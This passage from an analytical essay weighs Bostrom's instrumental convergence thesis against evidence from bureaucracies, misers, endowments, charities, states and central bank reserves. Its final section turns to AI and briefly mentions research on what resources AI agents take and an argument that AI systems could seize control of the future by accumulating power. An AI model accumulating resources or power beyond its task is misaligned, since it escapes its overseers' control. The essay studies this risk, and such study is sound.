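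These cuts are evidence about officials' power, not their wishes. Many employees and their unions went to court to stop the dismissals. Others accepted several months' pay to leave, which mattered more to someone near retirement than the size of the agency. A theory that treats the agency as a single agent doesn't account for this.

### Separating officials' wishes from public demand

Governments grow partly because people want more from them. Richer and older populations, for example, tend to want more health care. The economist Thomas Borcherding estimated that rising public demand, which he measured through income, wealth and population, could explain only about half of the growth in the public sector (cited in Kiewiet 1991, *Bureaucrats and Budgetary Outcomes*).

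The other half has several possible causes besides officials. Borcherding's measures could easily miss some public demand, such as the demand that follows a war or a new disease. Companies that sell to the government also lobby for spending. Services such as teaching become more expensive over time because wages rise with those in the rest of the economy, while a teacher can't easily teach many more pupils.

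Budget requests would provide more direct evidence. A researcher could compare what each agency first requested with its workload, what voters told pollsters they wanted, and what the legislature granted. If requests kept rising while workload and public support stayed flat, officials would be the likely source of the increase. American agencies usually send their requests to the White House in private. One exception is the National Cancer Institute, which since 1971 has had to send its estimate of its needs directly to the president, and which publishes the figure. Requests are still imperfect evidence, because an official who expects a 10% cut has reason to ask for more than she wants.

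Sometimes the legislature clearly pushes for more spending than the agency does. In 2012 the US Army told Congress that it could go several years without buying more upgraded Abrams tanks. Congress funded them anyway, partly to keep a factory in Ohio open. Counting how often legislatures grant more than agencies request would show whether this case is typical, though the count would have to allow for the White House's influence on those requests.

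The fallback in a budget vote offers a cleaner test. Niskanen assumed that a legislature that refuses the agency's offer gets nothing. Suppose instead that refusal would still leave the public with 10 miles of road, at cost, and so with a surplus of 600 million dollars. Voters would then reject any offer that left them with less, and since

$$80Q - 2Q^2 = 600$$

at both 10 and 30 miles, the agency could get at most 30 miles through instead of 40. With a fallback of 20 miles it could get only 20. If the budget simply followed what voters wanted, they would get 20 miles whatever the fallback was.

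In the early 1980s, Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal used this idea to study school districts in Oregon, where voters had to approve budgets above a limit fixed by law. Districts that faced a worse fallback if voters said no tended to spend more, as expected if school boards use the threat of a bad alternative to get larger budgets. This is some of the best evidence for Niskanen's view, but it comes from small local bodies whose voters could only accept or reject a budget, while most national agencies have to deal with a committee that can change the amount.

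## Whether saved resources become an end in themselves

A woman who has saved for years to buy a house may find, once she has the money, that she doesn't want to spend it. Having the money has then changed from an instrumental goal into a final one. Many useless hoards could have begun this way, and the best evidence that one did is how its holder behaves as the money becomes less useful.

### Mill and Simmel on the love of money

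In *Utilitarianism* (1863), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that people ultimately desire only happiness, so he had to explain why some seem to want money for itself. He thought money was originally no more desirable than "any heap of glittering pebbles" and gained its appeal by association with the things it buys. The wish to have it can then grow stronger than the wish to use it, and can keep growing while the desires it once served fade. Mill says much the same of power and fame, except that these also bring some immediate pleasure.

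Mill also describes a different process, in which a person keeps doing something out of habit after she has stopped wanting what it brings. A retired shopkeeper who still saves every penny may love money, or she may save out of habit and never have asked herself why. Asking her might be enough to change her behavior if it is only a habit, but it would do little if she loves money.

In the "Hedonism" chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore objected that Mill contradicts himself, because people who desire money for itself desire something other than pleasure. The objection matters more for Mill's ethics than for hoarding, because a miser will keep his coins whether he wants the coins themselves or the pleasure of owning them.

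The German sociologist Georg Simmel explained in *The Philosophy of Money* (1900) why money is especially likely to become an end. Its owner can use it for almost anything, whereas a hammer has only a few uses. A sum of money is therefore worth slightly more than any one thing it could buy, because it also gives its owner a choice, which she loses when she spends it. Simmel's miser enjoys having this power without using it. Things he bought might disappoint him, but money has no qualities of its own to disappoint him. Simmel also thought it was often practical to treat a means as an end, since a person with many steps ahead of her works better if she concentrates on the next one.

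On both accounts, people come to love money because it is so useful. Few people grow attached to unused bus tickets.

### Working for chocolates that nobody could keep

The psychologist Christopher Hsee and three colleagues tried to observe pointless accumulation in a laboratory. Their 2013 paper, *Overearning*, is named after their term for giving up leisure to earn more than one needs. Bownds (2013) quotes their description of the method in a blog post, also titled *Overearning*. Participants each sat at a computer with a headset. For five minutes they could listen to music, or press a key to interrupt it with a noise and work towards earning chocolates. In the next five minutes they could eat the chocolates but not earn more. They knew from the start that they would have to leave any uneaten chocolates behind, and that their only aim was to make themselves as happy as possible.

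The researchers gave some participants a chocolate for every 20 times they listened to a noise like someone sawing wood, and others one for every 120. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Why You're Working Too Hard* (2013), the high earners earned 10.7 chocolates on average and ate only 4.3, so they listened to about 128 noises for chocolates they didn't eat. The low earners earned 2.5. The Association for Psychological Science's *High Earnings Can Hamper Happiness* reports that a separate group, who only read about the procedure, thought that about four chocolates would be enough.

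Hsee and his colleagues concluded that people work until they feel tired rather than until they have enough, a tendency they call mindless accumulation. They say people worked about the same amount whatever the rate of pay. The averages fit that claim only loosely, because they imply at least 214 noises for the high earners and at least 300 for the low earners. But the high earners needed only 86 noises to earn the chocolates they ate.

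Some of the waste may have been prudent. Suppose a participant might want anything from 0 to 8 chocolates, all amounts equally likely, and would find missing a chocolate ten times as bad as hearing 20 noises. She should then earn about seven under the rule for a prudent reserve, although she will want only four on average. Earning nearly eleven is harder to justify.

Precaution can't explain the second experiment, in which extra earnings did harm. Participants earned jokes, and the computer then spent three minutes showing them all the jokes they had earned, so each extra joke left less time to read the others. The best number was about 6.6 on average. Participants who started work straight away earned 11.3, which left about 16 seconds for each joke. Participants who were first asked how many jokes they wanted went on to earn 6.9 and were happier.

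If people had come to value jokes for their own sake, a simple question should have had little effect on them. The effect was large, which suggests habit or inattention and is closer to Mill's account of habit than to his account of the love of money.

In the third experiment, participants earned a chocolate for every 10 noises, and some learned when they reached 12 chocolates that they could earn no more. Chuniversiteit's *You really shouldn't spend so much time working*, a summary of the paper, says that people without the cap earned about 15 chocolates on average and people with it earned about 9, but both groups ate about 7. The people with the cap listened to more music and were happier.

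These averages also suggest that participants differed widely. If everyone had wanted to earn about 15, the cap would have lowered the average to 12. But if half would have stopped at 6 and half at 24, the average would be 15 without the cap and 9 with it, as in the experiment. Other mixtures would fit too, but many participants probably stopped near the point where they had enough.

Later studies have found overearning in new samples. *When enough is not enough* (2020) reports a laboratory study of 153 people in which those who scored higher on a measure of greed overearned more. A follow-up survey suggested that greedy people care more about pursuing wealth, not that they mind the work less. In another laboratory study, the 133 of 185 participants who returned for a second session still overearned, but less than before. *Mind over money* (2026) found that reminders of money increased overearning,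 and that the reminders had less effect on people who had just done an eight-minute guided meditation.

In this research, the link with greed looks most like a love of wealth. *The good, bad and ugly of dispositional greed* (Zeelenberg and Breugelmans, 2022) describes greed as a stable trait that most people have to a moderate degree. It cites evidence that greedy people work harder and earn more in the laboratory but are less satisfied with their lives. If so, mindless habit may explain much of the average person's overearning, while a minority want more for its own sake. Each of these experiments lasted only minutes, so none can show how a person's goals change over decades.

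### Why the very rich keep saving

In economists' standard account of saving, the life-cycle model, people save while they work to spend in retirement. Carroll (2000), in *Why Do the Rich Save So Much?*, argues that a version of this model describes the typical American household well but fails for the richest 1%. Even when he assumed that people were very patient and also saved against bad luck, the model predicted far less wealth than the richest 1% held in surveys from the 1980s and 1990s.

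The richest households also didn't noticeably run down their wealth in old age. They could have bought annuities, which pay an income for life, and spent everything without the risk of outliving their money. The average household over 65 held about 55% of its wealth in annuities and similar forms, including its home, but the richest 1% held only 10%. Carroll accepts that an annuity would be little help with a sudden, enormous medical bill, but no medical bill could explain the largest fortunes. He calculates that Bill Gates, with 40 billion dollars earning 10% a year, would have had to spend over 10 million dollars a day on things that don't last just to stop getting richer.

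Saving for heirs doesn't seem to explain it either. Only 2% of the richest households named leaving an inheritance as their most important reason to save, and only 4% put it among their top five. Hardly any of the wealthy elderly people without children said they spent more than their income. In tax records of people who died in 1982, those without children left almost exactly as much on average as those with children.

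Carroll proposes instead that people get satisfaction from having wealth as well as from spending it, and that the satisfaction from spending fades faster. (He calls this the "capitalist spirit", after Weber.) In the version he solves, a person who spends $c$ over her life and keeps $s$ values one more unit of spending at $1/c^2$ and one more unit of wealth at $1/(s+1)$. She does best when these are equal, so

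$$c^2 = s + 1$$

If one unit is $1 million, a person with $5 million spends $2 million and keeps $3 million, while a person with $109 million spends $10 million and keeps $99 million. A person with $1 million or less spends everything.

All these people have the same tastes, but only the rich ones accumulate wealth. A taste for holding wealth could therefore be common even if most people's savings don't show it. Carroll suspects that the rest of us would behave like the rich if we had their money, but the surveys in which most people turn down enormous prizes suggest that many would not.

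The main difficulty is that the model doesn't specify why wealth is satisfying. Carroll notes that a love of money, a wish for status or power, pride in doing a job well, and a plan to endow a foundation would all produce nearly the same saving. The railway owner Cornelius Vanderbilt thought that anyone who gave away his surplus money would give away control with it. The oil magnate H. L. Hunt said that money was just a way of keeping score. Vanderbilt's reason is instrumental and Hunt's is much less so, but an observer couldn't tell this from their bank balances.

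Biographies can sometimes reveal whether wealth has become an end in itself. Carroll quotes the historian Frederic Jaher, who reports that Andrew Carnegie and the mining magnate William Boyce Thompson promised themselves they would retire at a certain level of wealth, but kept going. Wealth seems to have become an end for them, although Carnegie gave away more than 90% of his fortune before he died, which a man who loved money for itself would be unlikely to do. Perhaps he enjoyed business, or thought of better uses for the money as he got richer.

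People's behaviour near death provides a stronger test, because money can do little more for its owner. Kaplow (2009) argues in *Utility from Accumulation* that several patterns of saving and giving that otherwise look irrational make more sense if some people enjoy merely holding wealth. Wojciech Kopczuk found in 2007 that wealthy Americans who had been terminally ill for months or years left estates 15% to 20% smaller than similar people who died suddenly, apparently because they had arranged their affairs to reduce tax. They cared what happened to the money, but many had evidently put off these arrangements until they knew they were dying. Kopczuk concluded that the wish to hold on to their wealth while they were alive had outweighed this concern. That wish might still be instrumental, since a parent who keeps her fortune also keeps some influence over her children.

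### Universities that cut spending after a loss

A university's stated mission makes it easier to judge what its savings are for. In 1990 the legal scholar Henry Hansmann asked why universities have endowments. He thought there were several good reasons, including a cushion against hard times and protection for intellectual freedom, but that the usual spending rules served most of these purposes badly. He suspected that many universities treated the endowment as "an objective in its own right". Brown, Dimmock and colleagues (2010) set out to test this idea in *How University Endowments Respond to Financial Market Shocks*.

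They studied about 200 American doctoral universities from 1987 to 2009. Most such universities pay out a fixed share of the endowment's average value over several years, such as 5% of the three-year average. Under a rule like this, a fall in the stock market should not affect the same year's payout. If a university used its endowment as a cushion, the payout might even rise.

Many universities did the opposite, cutting what they paid out of their endowments after losses. Compared with similar universities in the same state and year, a university whose endowment lost 10% cut its payout by about 10.8%, while one whose endowment gained 10% raised its payout by only about 3%. A university that lost money equal to a tenth of its annual budget ended that year with 2.9% fewer tenured and tenure-track professors, and lost a further 6.1% the next year. It also cut secretaries and maintenance workers,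 but not administrators.

These cuts did little to restore the endowments. Suppose a university has an endowment of 110 million dollars and would normally pay out 5 million. If the endowment loses 10%, it shrinks by 11 million. Cutting the payout by 10.8% saves 540,000 dollars, about a twentieth of the loss, in a year when the university may badly need the money.

A prudent trustee might still make some cuts, because a university that permanently loses a tenth of its endowment must eventually spend about a tenth less from it. But prudence doesn't easily explain why universities reacted so much more to losses than to gains. Brown and colleagues found that this lopsided reaction came entirely from universities whose endowment was within 10% of its value when the current president took office. Crossing that starting value changes whether the endowment has grown or shrunk under the president,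 but it doesn't suddenly change what the university needs.

This suggests an agency problem as much as a desire for a large endowment for its own sake. The president may want a larger endowment as evidence of her success, which would make it a means to her own goals. But an endowment is most likely to be near its starting value early in a president's term, so the explanation might be that new presidents are more cautious.

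The finding is also disputed. The version that Brown and colleagues published in 2014 still reports that universities reacted to losses but not to gains. *The Impact of Endowment Shocks on Payouts* (2019), which covers more than 700 universities over the same years, found that payouts responded equally to both. Its larger sample may explain the difference if only the big research universities behave as Brown and colleagues describe. Neither study shows whether endowments are too large, because a university could smooth its payouts and still hold several times its prudent reserve.

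### The March of Dimes after the polio vaccine

An organisation that achieves its mission faces a starker choice than a university does. Franklin Roosevelt, who had lost the use of his legs to an illness diagnosed as polio, founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in 1938. It became known as the March of Dimes, after its fundraising campaign. It paid for patients' care and for much of the research behind Jonas Salk's vaccine, which a huge trial showed to be effective in 1955. Polio cases in the United States fell from about 58,000 in 1952 to fewer than 6,000 in 1957.

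The sociologist David Sills studied the organisation's local volunteers during this period. In *The Volunteers* (1957), he argued that an organisation can survive achieving its goal by adopting a new one. He called this the succession of goals and distinguished it from the displacement of goals, in which an organisation neglects its purpose to look after itself. In 1958, the March of Dimes announced that it would take on birth defects and arthritis. It later dropped arthritis and added premature birth.

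The March of Dimes had to hold an emergency appeal in 1954 to pay for the care of polio patients, so it had not been hoarding cash. The resource it kept was a national network of chapters whose volunteers knew how to raise money. Such a network would be useful for almost any cause in children's health, and a new charity would have needed years to build one. If the organisation's final goal was healthier children, keeping the network was a sensible instrumental choice.

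If the March of Dimes' final goal was to defeat polio, its choice to move on to birth defects is harder to explain, because polio was still widespread in other countries. In 1988 it still paralysed an estimated 350,000 people a year worldwide. American donors could see birth defects in their own towns, so that cause was a better way to keep the network together. The resources may therefore have helped to determine the goal. However, the organisation's leaders may have thought of polio as an American problem, as the founders probably had.

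The Townsend movement is a clearer example of an organisation that continued for its own sake. It campaigned for old-age pensions in the 1930s and lost much of its support after the government introduced Social Security. In 1955 the sociologist Sheldon Messinger described how its leaders kept it going by selling vitamins and holding social events, which did very little for its original cause.

### The Gates Foundation's closing date

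In May 2025, Bill Gates announced that he would give away almost all his remaining wealth through the Gates Foundation and that the foundation would close at the end of 2045. It expects to spend more than $200 billion before then, about twice what it spent in its first 25 years. It had previously planned to close 20 years after its founders' deaths.

Whether a foundation should spend all its money and close depends on how much good the money can do now compared with later. Suppose a foundation has 100 billion dollars and earns 6% a year. It can spend 6 billion a year forever, or about 8.7 billion a year for 20 years and then nothing. It should choose to close after 20 years if the extra 2.7 billion a year would do more good over that time than 6 billion a year would do afterward. Gates argued that the problems his foundation works on are urgent, and that other rich people will be able to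 deal with future problems.

Gates's decision to close his foundation is how an agent behaves when money is still a means. Carroll also used Gates as an example of a man who could hardly spend fast enough to stop getting richer, so decades of accumulation don't prove that someone has come to love money for itself. But his decision is weak evidence about how institutions behave when nobody forces them to stop, because a living founder made it. The foundation's staff might have chosen differently, since they will lose their jobs.

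### When the love of money comes from its usefulness

If someone has come to value money for itself, his hoard gives little direct support to Goal Pursuit, because he no longer wants the money as a means to something else. A miser who would keep his gold on a desert island, where it could buy nothing, is as poor an example of instrumental convergence as a stamp collector.

His history might still support a related claim. If Mill and Simmel are right, he loves gold because it was once useful to him, and people who started with very different goals could end up loving it too. A general who wanted to save his country and a preacher who wanted to save souls might both come to want power for itself. This would look like the convergence that the thesis predicts, but its cause would be the tendency, which human minds seem to have, to grow attached to whatever has often helped them. An agent that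 worked out what its goals required each time it acted would not need such attachments.

The two kinds of hoarder should also respond differently when their original reason for saving disappears. A company that kept cash abroad because of a tax had a reason to bring it home when the tax went away, but a miser may keep saving. However, a miser may be less of a threat to other people than an ambitious person with the same fortune, because the miser won't spend it on an army or an election.

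Cases where a means becomes an end also count against another part of Bostrom's thesis. He expects capable agents to protect their final goals from change, because an agent whose goals change will stop working towards the old ones. A young woman saving for a house should therefore want not to become someone who, decades later, can't bear to spend the money on one. Most people take no precautions against this, perhaps because the change is too gradual to notice.

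Some founders take precautions to keep their institutions from holding money indefinitely. Julius Rosenwald, who made his fortune at the retailer Sears, Roebuck and helped pay for thousands of schools for Black children in the American South, distrusted permanent endowments. He required his fund to spend all its money within 25 years of his death. He died in 1932, and the fund closed in 1948, nine years before the deadline.

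## Whether rivals and the need to survive force institutions to accumulate

Unlike Rosenwald's fund, which chose to close, most institutions try to last, and many have rivals or enemies who would gain if they failed. Their environment may therefore explain much of what they accumulate, whatever their goals and however well they reason. Crises can eliminate institutions that save too little, and danger can give the rest good reason to save. An agent under no threat would face neither pressure, so hoards that arise this way are poor evidence of what it would do.

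### How survivors come to look prudent

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argues that markets select firms by their results, whatever their motives. A firm that makes a profit survives even if it was only lucky. He imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so before long the only travellers still moving are on that road, and an onlooker might credit them with foresight. If the petrol stations moved to another road, the pattern of travel would change even though no traveller had changed route.

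Saving could spread through a population of institutions in the same way. Suppose a country has 500 charities that save and 500 that spend everything they receive. Each decade, crises close 10% of the savers and 40% of the spenders. No charity changes its habits, and no new ones open.

| Decades | Savers left | Spenders left | Savers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| 1 | 450 | 300 | 60% |
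| 3 | 365 | 108 | 77% |
| 5 | 295 | 39 | 88% |

None of the charities has learned to save, but an observer who arrived after five decades might conclude that they had. New charities would weaken the effect but not remove it. If equal numbers of savers and spenders opened every decade, the share of savers would settle at 80%.

Someone who saw only the surviving charities also couldn't tell why they save. Suppose half of the charities that save do so because their trustees calculated a prudent reserve, and half because a miserly founder forbade them to spend. If both groups close at the same rate, the survivors will still be evenly split. A charity with ten times its prudent reserve is also at least as likely to survive a crisis as one with the right amount. Competition can limit excess saving, because a supermarket chain that leaves too much money idle may lose customers to a leaner one, but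 an endowed charity has no such rival.

A long life isn't good evidence that an institution did anything right, because some institutions could last by luck. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which a million pairs of Parisians toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair plays until the winner of the first toss is no longer ahead. About a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. We would need to know how many firms started alongside a century-old firm before crediting its survival to prudence.

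Selection can change a population only as fast as its members close and new ones open, so we can sometimes rule it out as the cause of a rapid change. American companies brought home most of their foreign cash within a year of the 2017 tax reform, so their managers must have decided to do it. Companies in risky industries tend to hold more cash, which could result from either selection or managers' decisions. A researcher could test this by checking whether companies save more after narrowly escaping bankruptcy. They would if their managers learn from experience, but they would go on saving at their old rate if selection explained everything.

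### Why a state might never feel safe

Selection probably has less effect on states, because they seldom disappear now. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal counted 207 states that existed at some point between 1816 and 2000. Of these, 66 ended, 50 of them violently, and very few of the violent endings came after 1945. The main argument for why states accumulate power is therefore based on how they respond to danger.

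*The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* (Waltz, 1988) describes power as a possibly useful means. Waltz contrasts this view, which belongs to his own school, neorealism, with that of Hans Morgenthau, an earlier theorist who thought statesmen want power for its own sake. If Waltz is right, states are a fairly clear case of instrumental convergence. An Islamic republic and a liberal democracy, for example, both want armies because either could be invaded.

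John Mearsheimer starts from similar premises in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) but draws a stronger conclusion. He assumes that no authority stands above states to protect them, which a review in the Virginia Quarterly Review says he compares to having no emergency number to call. He also assumes that every great power can harm the others and that none can be sure what another will want in ten years. If states care most about survival and plan sensibly, he argues, each should gain as much power as it can, because only a state that dominates its region is safe from its neighbours. A 2012 profile on the website of CNAS, a Washington think tank, describes him telling students that China will want to dominate Asia as the United States dominates its own hemisphere.

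Waltz thinks a state can have too much power as well as too little. A weak state may invite attack, but a very strong one may frighten others into arming and joining forces against it, so sensible statesmen try to have "an appropriate amount" of power. Theorists who share this view call themselves defensive realists. According to *The Best Defense*, a review of Mearsheimer's book in The National Interest, many of them expect states to stop well short of dominance where geography or technology favours the defender. Mearsheimer replies that even powerful states will seldom believe they have enough power.

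The disagreement is partly about how much danger states are in to begin with. Suppose a state has a 5% chance of losing its independence over the next generation. Dominating its region would cut the chance to 1%, but a failed attempt would unite its neighbours and raise it to 40%. If the attempt succeeds with probability $p$, it makes the state safer only when

$$0.01p + 0.40(1 - p) < 0.05$$

so the state would need about a 90% chance of success. If it already had a 30% chance of losing its independence, a 26% chance of success would be enough. Defensive realists think that most great powers are fairly safe already, while Mearsheimer thinks they can never be sure of it.

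Slenzok argues in *What Is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism* that Mearsheimer's theory rests on treating national survival as an absolute goal. A government with that goal should give up any amount of its people's income to cut the risk of conquest from 1% to 0.9%, much as Bostrom's agent would use any amount of resources to check its 32 paperclips. Real governments also build schools and hospitals, so they must be accepting some risk that they could have paid to reduce.

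### What bids for dominance have achieved

Both sides appeal to the same history. On Mearsheimer's account, Napoleonic France, Germany under the Kaiser and again under Hitler, and imperial Japan all tried to dominate their regions and failed, while the United States succeeded in the Western Hemisphere. ISSRA's *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics*, a Pakistani research institute's summary of his book, explains that he expects a state that dominates its region to stop others from dominating theirs.

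Defensive realists see the failures as evidence for their view, since each failed bid brought together a coalition that destroyed the government behind it. One success in five is far below the 90% that a fairly safe state needs in the example above, and the one success, by the United States, came against unusually weak neighbours. Mearsheimer answers that the losers were not foolish, since Germany came close to winning and Japan attacked the United States in 1941 only after an American oil embargo had left it with no good options. He also cites a count in which the side that started the war won 39 of 63 wars between 1815 and 1980.

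Governments mostly start wars they expect to win, so a 62% success rate in those wars doesn't show that attacking is usually a good idea. A state can also win several wars and later lose everything it gained, as Napoleon's France did.

The two theories conflict most directly over states that stopped expanding. After Otto von Bismarck unified Germany in 1871, he took no more territory in Europe in his remaining 19 years in power. Waltz's theory explains this easily, because further conquest would have united the other powers against Germany. Mearsheimer gives nearly the same explanation, adding that Germany was not yet strong enough to win a war against them. Cases like this can't refute his theory if he can always say that a state stopped because it was too weak to go on.

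A better test is a powerful country that could easily have expanded and didn't. In 1870 the US Senate refused to annex the Dominican Republic, although the Dominican government had agreed to it. Fareed Zakaria argues in *From Wealth to Power* (1998) that the United States expanded much less in the decades after its Civil War than its wealth would have allowed, because the federal government was too weak to use that wealth. Jack Snyder's *Myths of Empire* (1991) uses domestic politics to explain why states expand too much. German policy before 1914, for example, looks more like an agency problem than a response to danger. Industrialists and the navy wanted battleships, while landowners wanted tariffs on Russian grain. By backing each other's demands, they made more enemies for Germany than any of them intended.

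Mearsheimer's sample also has survivorship bias, because he studies great powers, and states usually become great powers by expanding. Sweden was one in the seventeenth century, lost most of its empire, stopped competing, and has not fought a war since 1814. Poland was also weak, and by 1795 its neighbours had annexed all of it. Restraint can evidently be safe or disastrous, depending on a state's neighbours.

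### How much foreign currency a country needs

Military power is hard to measure, but most central banks publish how much foreign currency they hold. They hold these reserves, mainly in bonds, so that the country can still pay for imports and repay foreign debts if foreigners suddenly stop lending to it, which economists call a sudden stop.

Aizenman and Lee (2005), in *International Reserves*, note that without a credible international lender of last resort, hoarding reserves is one of the few ways a developing country can limit the damage from a financial crisis. Argentina tried another way in the mid-1990s, when it arranged for commercial lenders to provide credit in an emergency, but the credit dried up as its crisis approached.

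Jeanne and Rancière (2011), in *The Optimal Level of International Reserves For Emerging Market Countries*, worked out how much a small country should hold as insurance against a sudden stop. The logic is that of the prudent reserve, except that a dollar is worth more in a crisis because the country is poorer then. A simplified version gives the best reserve, as a share of yearly output, as

$$\rho = \lambda + \gamma - \frac{\delta}{\pi\sigma}$$

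where $\lambda$ is the foreign debt that falls due in a crisis, $\gamma$ is the output the country loses, $\delta$ is the yearly cost of holding a dollar, $\pi$ is the yearly chance of a crisis, and $\sigma$ measures how much the country dislikes risk. Suppose the debt is 10% of output, the loss is 6.5%, a dollar costs 1.5 cents to hold, the chance of a crisis is 10% and $\sigma$ is 2. The best reserve is then 16.5% minus 7.5%, or 9% of output.

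Other estimates are similar. Jeanne (2007) found that reserves of about 10% of output are easy to justify for a typical emerging market. Mihailov and Nasir (2022), in *Sudden Stops, Productivity and the Optimal Level of International Reserves*, added production and growth to the model and arrived at 7.5%.

But the answer depends on numbers nobody can measure well. If the country expected a crisis to reduce its output by 15% and $\sigma$ were 4, it should hold about 21%. Jeanne and Rancière conclude that only a large expected loss combined with a strong dislike of risk can explain Asia's build-up of reserves. Those assumptions might not have seemed extreme to officials who had watched Indonesia's output fall by 13% in 1998.

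### Fear of a crisis or help for exporters

Some economists think the Asian reserves had little to do with fear. A government can help its exporters by selling its currency for dollars, which keeps the currency cheap. The dollars accumulate as a by-product.

Aizenman and Lee used data from 1980 to 2000 to test whether countries build up foreign reserves to compete for exports or to protect themselves against crises. Export growth and misaligned exchange rates explained almost none of the reserves, while openness to trade and recent crises explained much more. China's reserves rose from about 10% of output in 1994 to about 16% in 1998–2000, and the crises of the 1990s accounted for about five of those six percentage points. Reserves grew in Latin America but not in Asia after the Mexican crisis of 1994, and in Asia but not in Latin America after the Asian crisis of 1997.

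The regional pattern suggests fear as the motive, since a country has most reason to expect a crisis after its neighbours have had one. However, the study measures each crisis's effect by comparing the years before and after it, so the result includes anything else that changed at about the same time. The data also stop before the largest build-up. China's reserves grew from about $166 billion in 2000 to nearly $4 trillion in 2014. Aizenman and Lee later acknowledged in *Financial versus Monetary Mercantilism* (2007) that the two motives are hard to separate in East Asia.

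Although danger to a country encourages its government to save, leaders who may lose power can have less reason to. A finance minister who expects to lose the next election has little reason to leave money for her opponents to spend. Aizenman and Marion found that countries hold smaller reserves when corruption is worse or when later governments are more likely to misuse the money.

### Whether central banks simply want more

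In *The need for monetary reserves* (1966), the economist Fritz Machlup argued that no particular amount of reserves is necessary, and that the amount countries think they need reflects the ambitions of their monetary authorities. He compared central bankers to his wife, who wanted a few more dresses however many she had, partly to keep up with her neighbours.

Cheung and Qian's *Hoarding of International Reserves* (2007) examined whether ten East Asian economies tried to keep up with their neighbours' reserves. It found signs that they did, especially after 1997, though the effect varied from one economy to another. Keeping up may be sensible. If speculators attack whichever currency has the smallest reserves behind it, each country needs more than its neighbours, and all of them can end up with larger reserves and no more safety. The International Monetary Fund said in 2011 that officials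 also compare themselves with similar countries because they find it hard to calculate how much they need, and that this probably pushes everyone's holdings up.

Countries that try to hold more reserves than others will accumulate endlessly only if they give little weight to their own needs. Suppose ten countries each need $100 billion in reserves and start with that amount. If each tries every year to hold 10% more than the others held the year before, their reserves will reach about $259 billion each after ten years and keep growing. If each instead aims halfway between that target and its own need, reserves will settle at about $111 billion each.

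China's recent record is closer to the second case. Its reserves fell by about a trillion dollars between mid-2014 and early 2017, as investors moved money abroad and the central bank sold dollars to support the yuan. They have never returned to their peak. Liu Kaixiong (2026) reported for the state news agency, Xinhua, that they stood at $3.405 trillion at the end of October 2026. That is about a sixth of China's yearly output, compared with nearly half in 2010. A central bank that always wanted more than last year would probably have rebuilt its reserves by now. However, the economist Brad Setser has argued that China's state banks hold a lot of foreign currency that the official figure leaves out.

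Small changes in the total value of a central bank's reserves are poor evidence of what it wants, because the bonds and currencies it holds change in value. China's reserves fell by $38.1 billion in September 2026, and Xinhua's *China's forex reserves fall 1.11 pct in September* (2026) reports that officials blamed exchange rates and asset prices. Gold purchases are more deliberate. China's central bank bought 740,000 ounces that month, its 23rd consecutive month of buying. It may want safer reserves more than larger ones. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves in 2022 after Russia invaded Ukraine, but no foreign government can freeze gold that a country keeps in its own vaults.

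### Institutions with little to fear

If insecurity drives accumulation, states with a strong protector should accumulate less military power, and several do. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948 and has relied on allies since. Japan kept its defence spending at about 1% of output for decades under American protection, though it could have afforded far more. States also seem to spend more when protection becomes less certain. In June 2025, with Russia still fighting in Ukraine and European governments unsure of American support, NATO set a target of spending 5% of output on defence and related needs by 2035.

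The evidence from currency reserves is more mixed. The United States can create dollars itself and holds only about $40 billion in foreign currency. Canada has a permanent arrangement to obtain dollars from the US Federal Reserve, and its reserves equal about 5% of its output. Japan and Switzerland have the same arrangement, but their reserves equal about 30% of output in Japan and more than three-quarters in Switzerland. Both countries acquired much of this money while trying to stop their currencies from rising, so protection against a sudden stop in capital inflows gives them no reason to give it up.

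Socialist Hungary was the nearest thing to a large trial of secure institutions, because the state covered companies' losses and hardly ever let one close. The economist János Kornai reported in *Economics of Shortage* (1980) that these companies hoarded materials and workers, and that their demand for new investment was almost insatiable. The need to survive can't explain this, because their survival was hardly in doubt. But managers had a good reason to stockpile because deliveries were unreliable, and the state paid for it.

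Bostrom expects an agent without rivals to keep accumulating because it would keep finding uses for more resources, whether or not it felt threatened. Armies and emergency reserves give that claim little support if their owners would stop accumulating once they felt safe, as the protected states suggest many would. The revolutionaries who seized control of armies and courts also give it little support, since most of them had enemies trying to overthrow them. But none of this refutes Bostrom. Waltz, in *Structural Realism after the Cold War*, accepts that a theory no longer applies once the conditions it assumes have changed. A theory of how threatened states behave assumes a threat, so it doesn't apply to an agent without rivals.

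Norway is a better case for Bostrom. It has powerful allies and no trouble borrowing, yet it has built up a fund of about $2 trillion, more than $350,000 for each resident. Oil and gas revenue started the fund, but investment returns now make up well over half of its value. The money is meant to benefit both present and future generations, so Norway has a use for more of it however safe it feels. A secure agent may therefore keep accumulating if its goals extend far enough into the future. Norway did not have to take the money by force, though, and it limits how much it saves by spending part of the fund every year.

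A fairer test would use institutions that have no competitors, can't easily fail and are allowed to keep what they save. Universities with large endowments come close, but they compete for status. Water companies with a legal monopoly might be better, especially where a government has promised to cover their losses. A researcher could compare their reserves before and after such a promise. If the companies held reserves because they were insecure, they should run them down, but if they were saving for distant projects, such as replacing every pipe in a city, they should keep saving. Countries that adopt the euro offer a similar test, because they no longer have their own currency to defend. However, part of any fall in their reserves would be an accounting change, because the euros they already held would stop counting as foreign currency.

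## Whether evidence from institutions carries over to AI systems

Even a water company with no rivals and a government guarantee consists of people with careers to protect and laws to obey, while an AI system might have neither. Writers have therefore argued about whether institutions are a fair comparison. Since 2025, researchers have also begun to measure what resources AI agents take when a task allows it.

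### The case for AI catastrophe, applied to companies

Grace breaks the standard case for AI catastrophe into three steps: superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals, the outcomes they want will probably be terrible for people, and they will be able to take control of the future, either quickly or by accumulating power. She replaces "AI system" with "corporation" and finds that almost all of the argument still applies. Companies pursue goals because doing so is profitable. Nobody knows how to give a company exactly the goals the public would choose, and one that pursued only revenue could serve its customers for years before using its influence against them. Companies can also do things no individual can.

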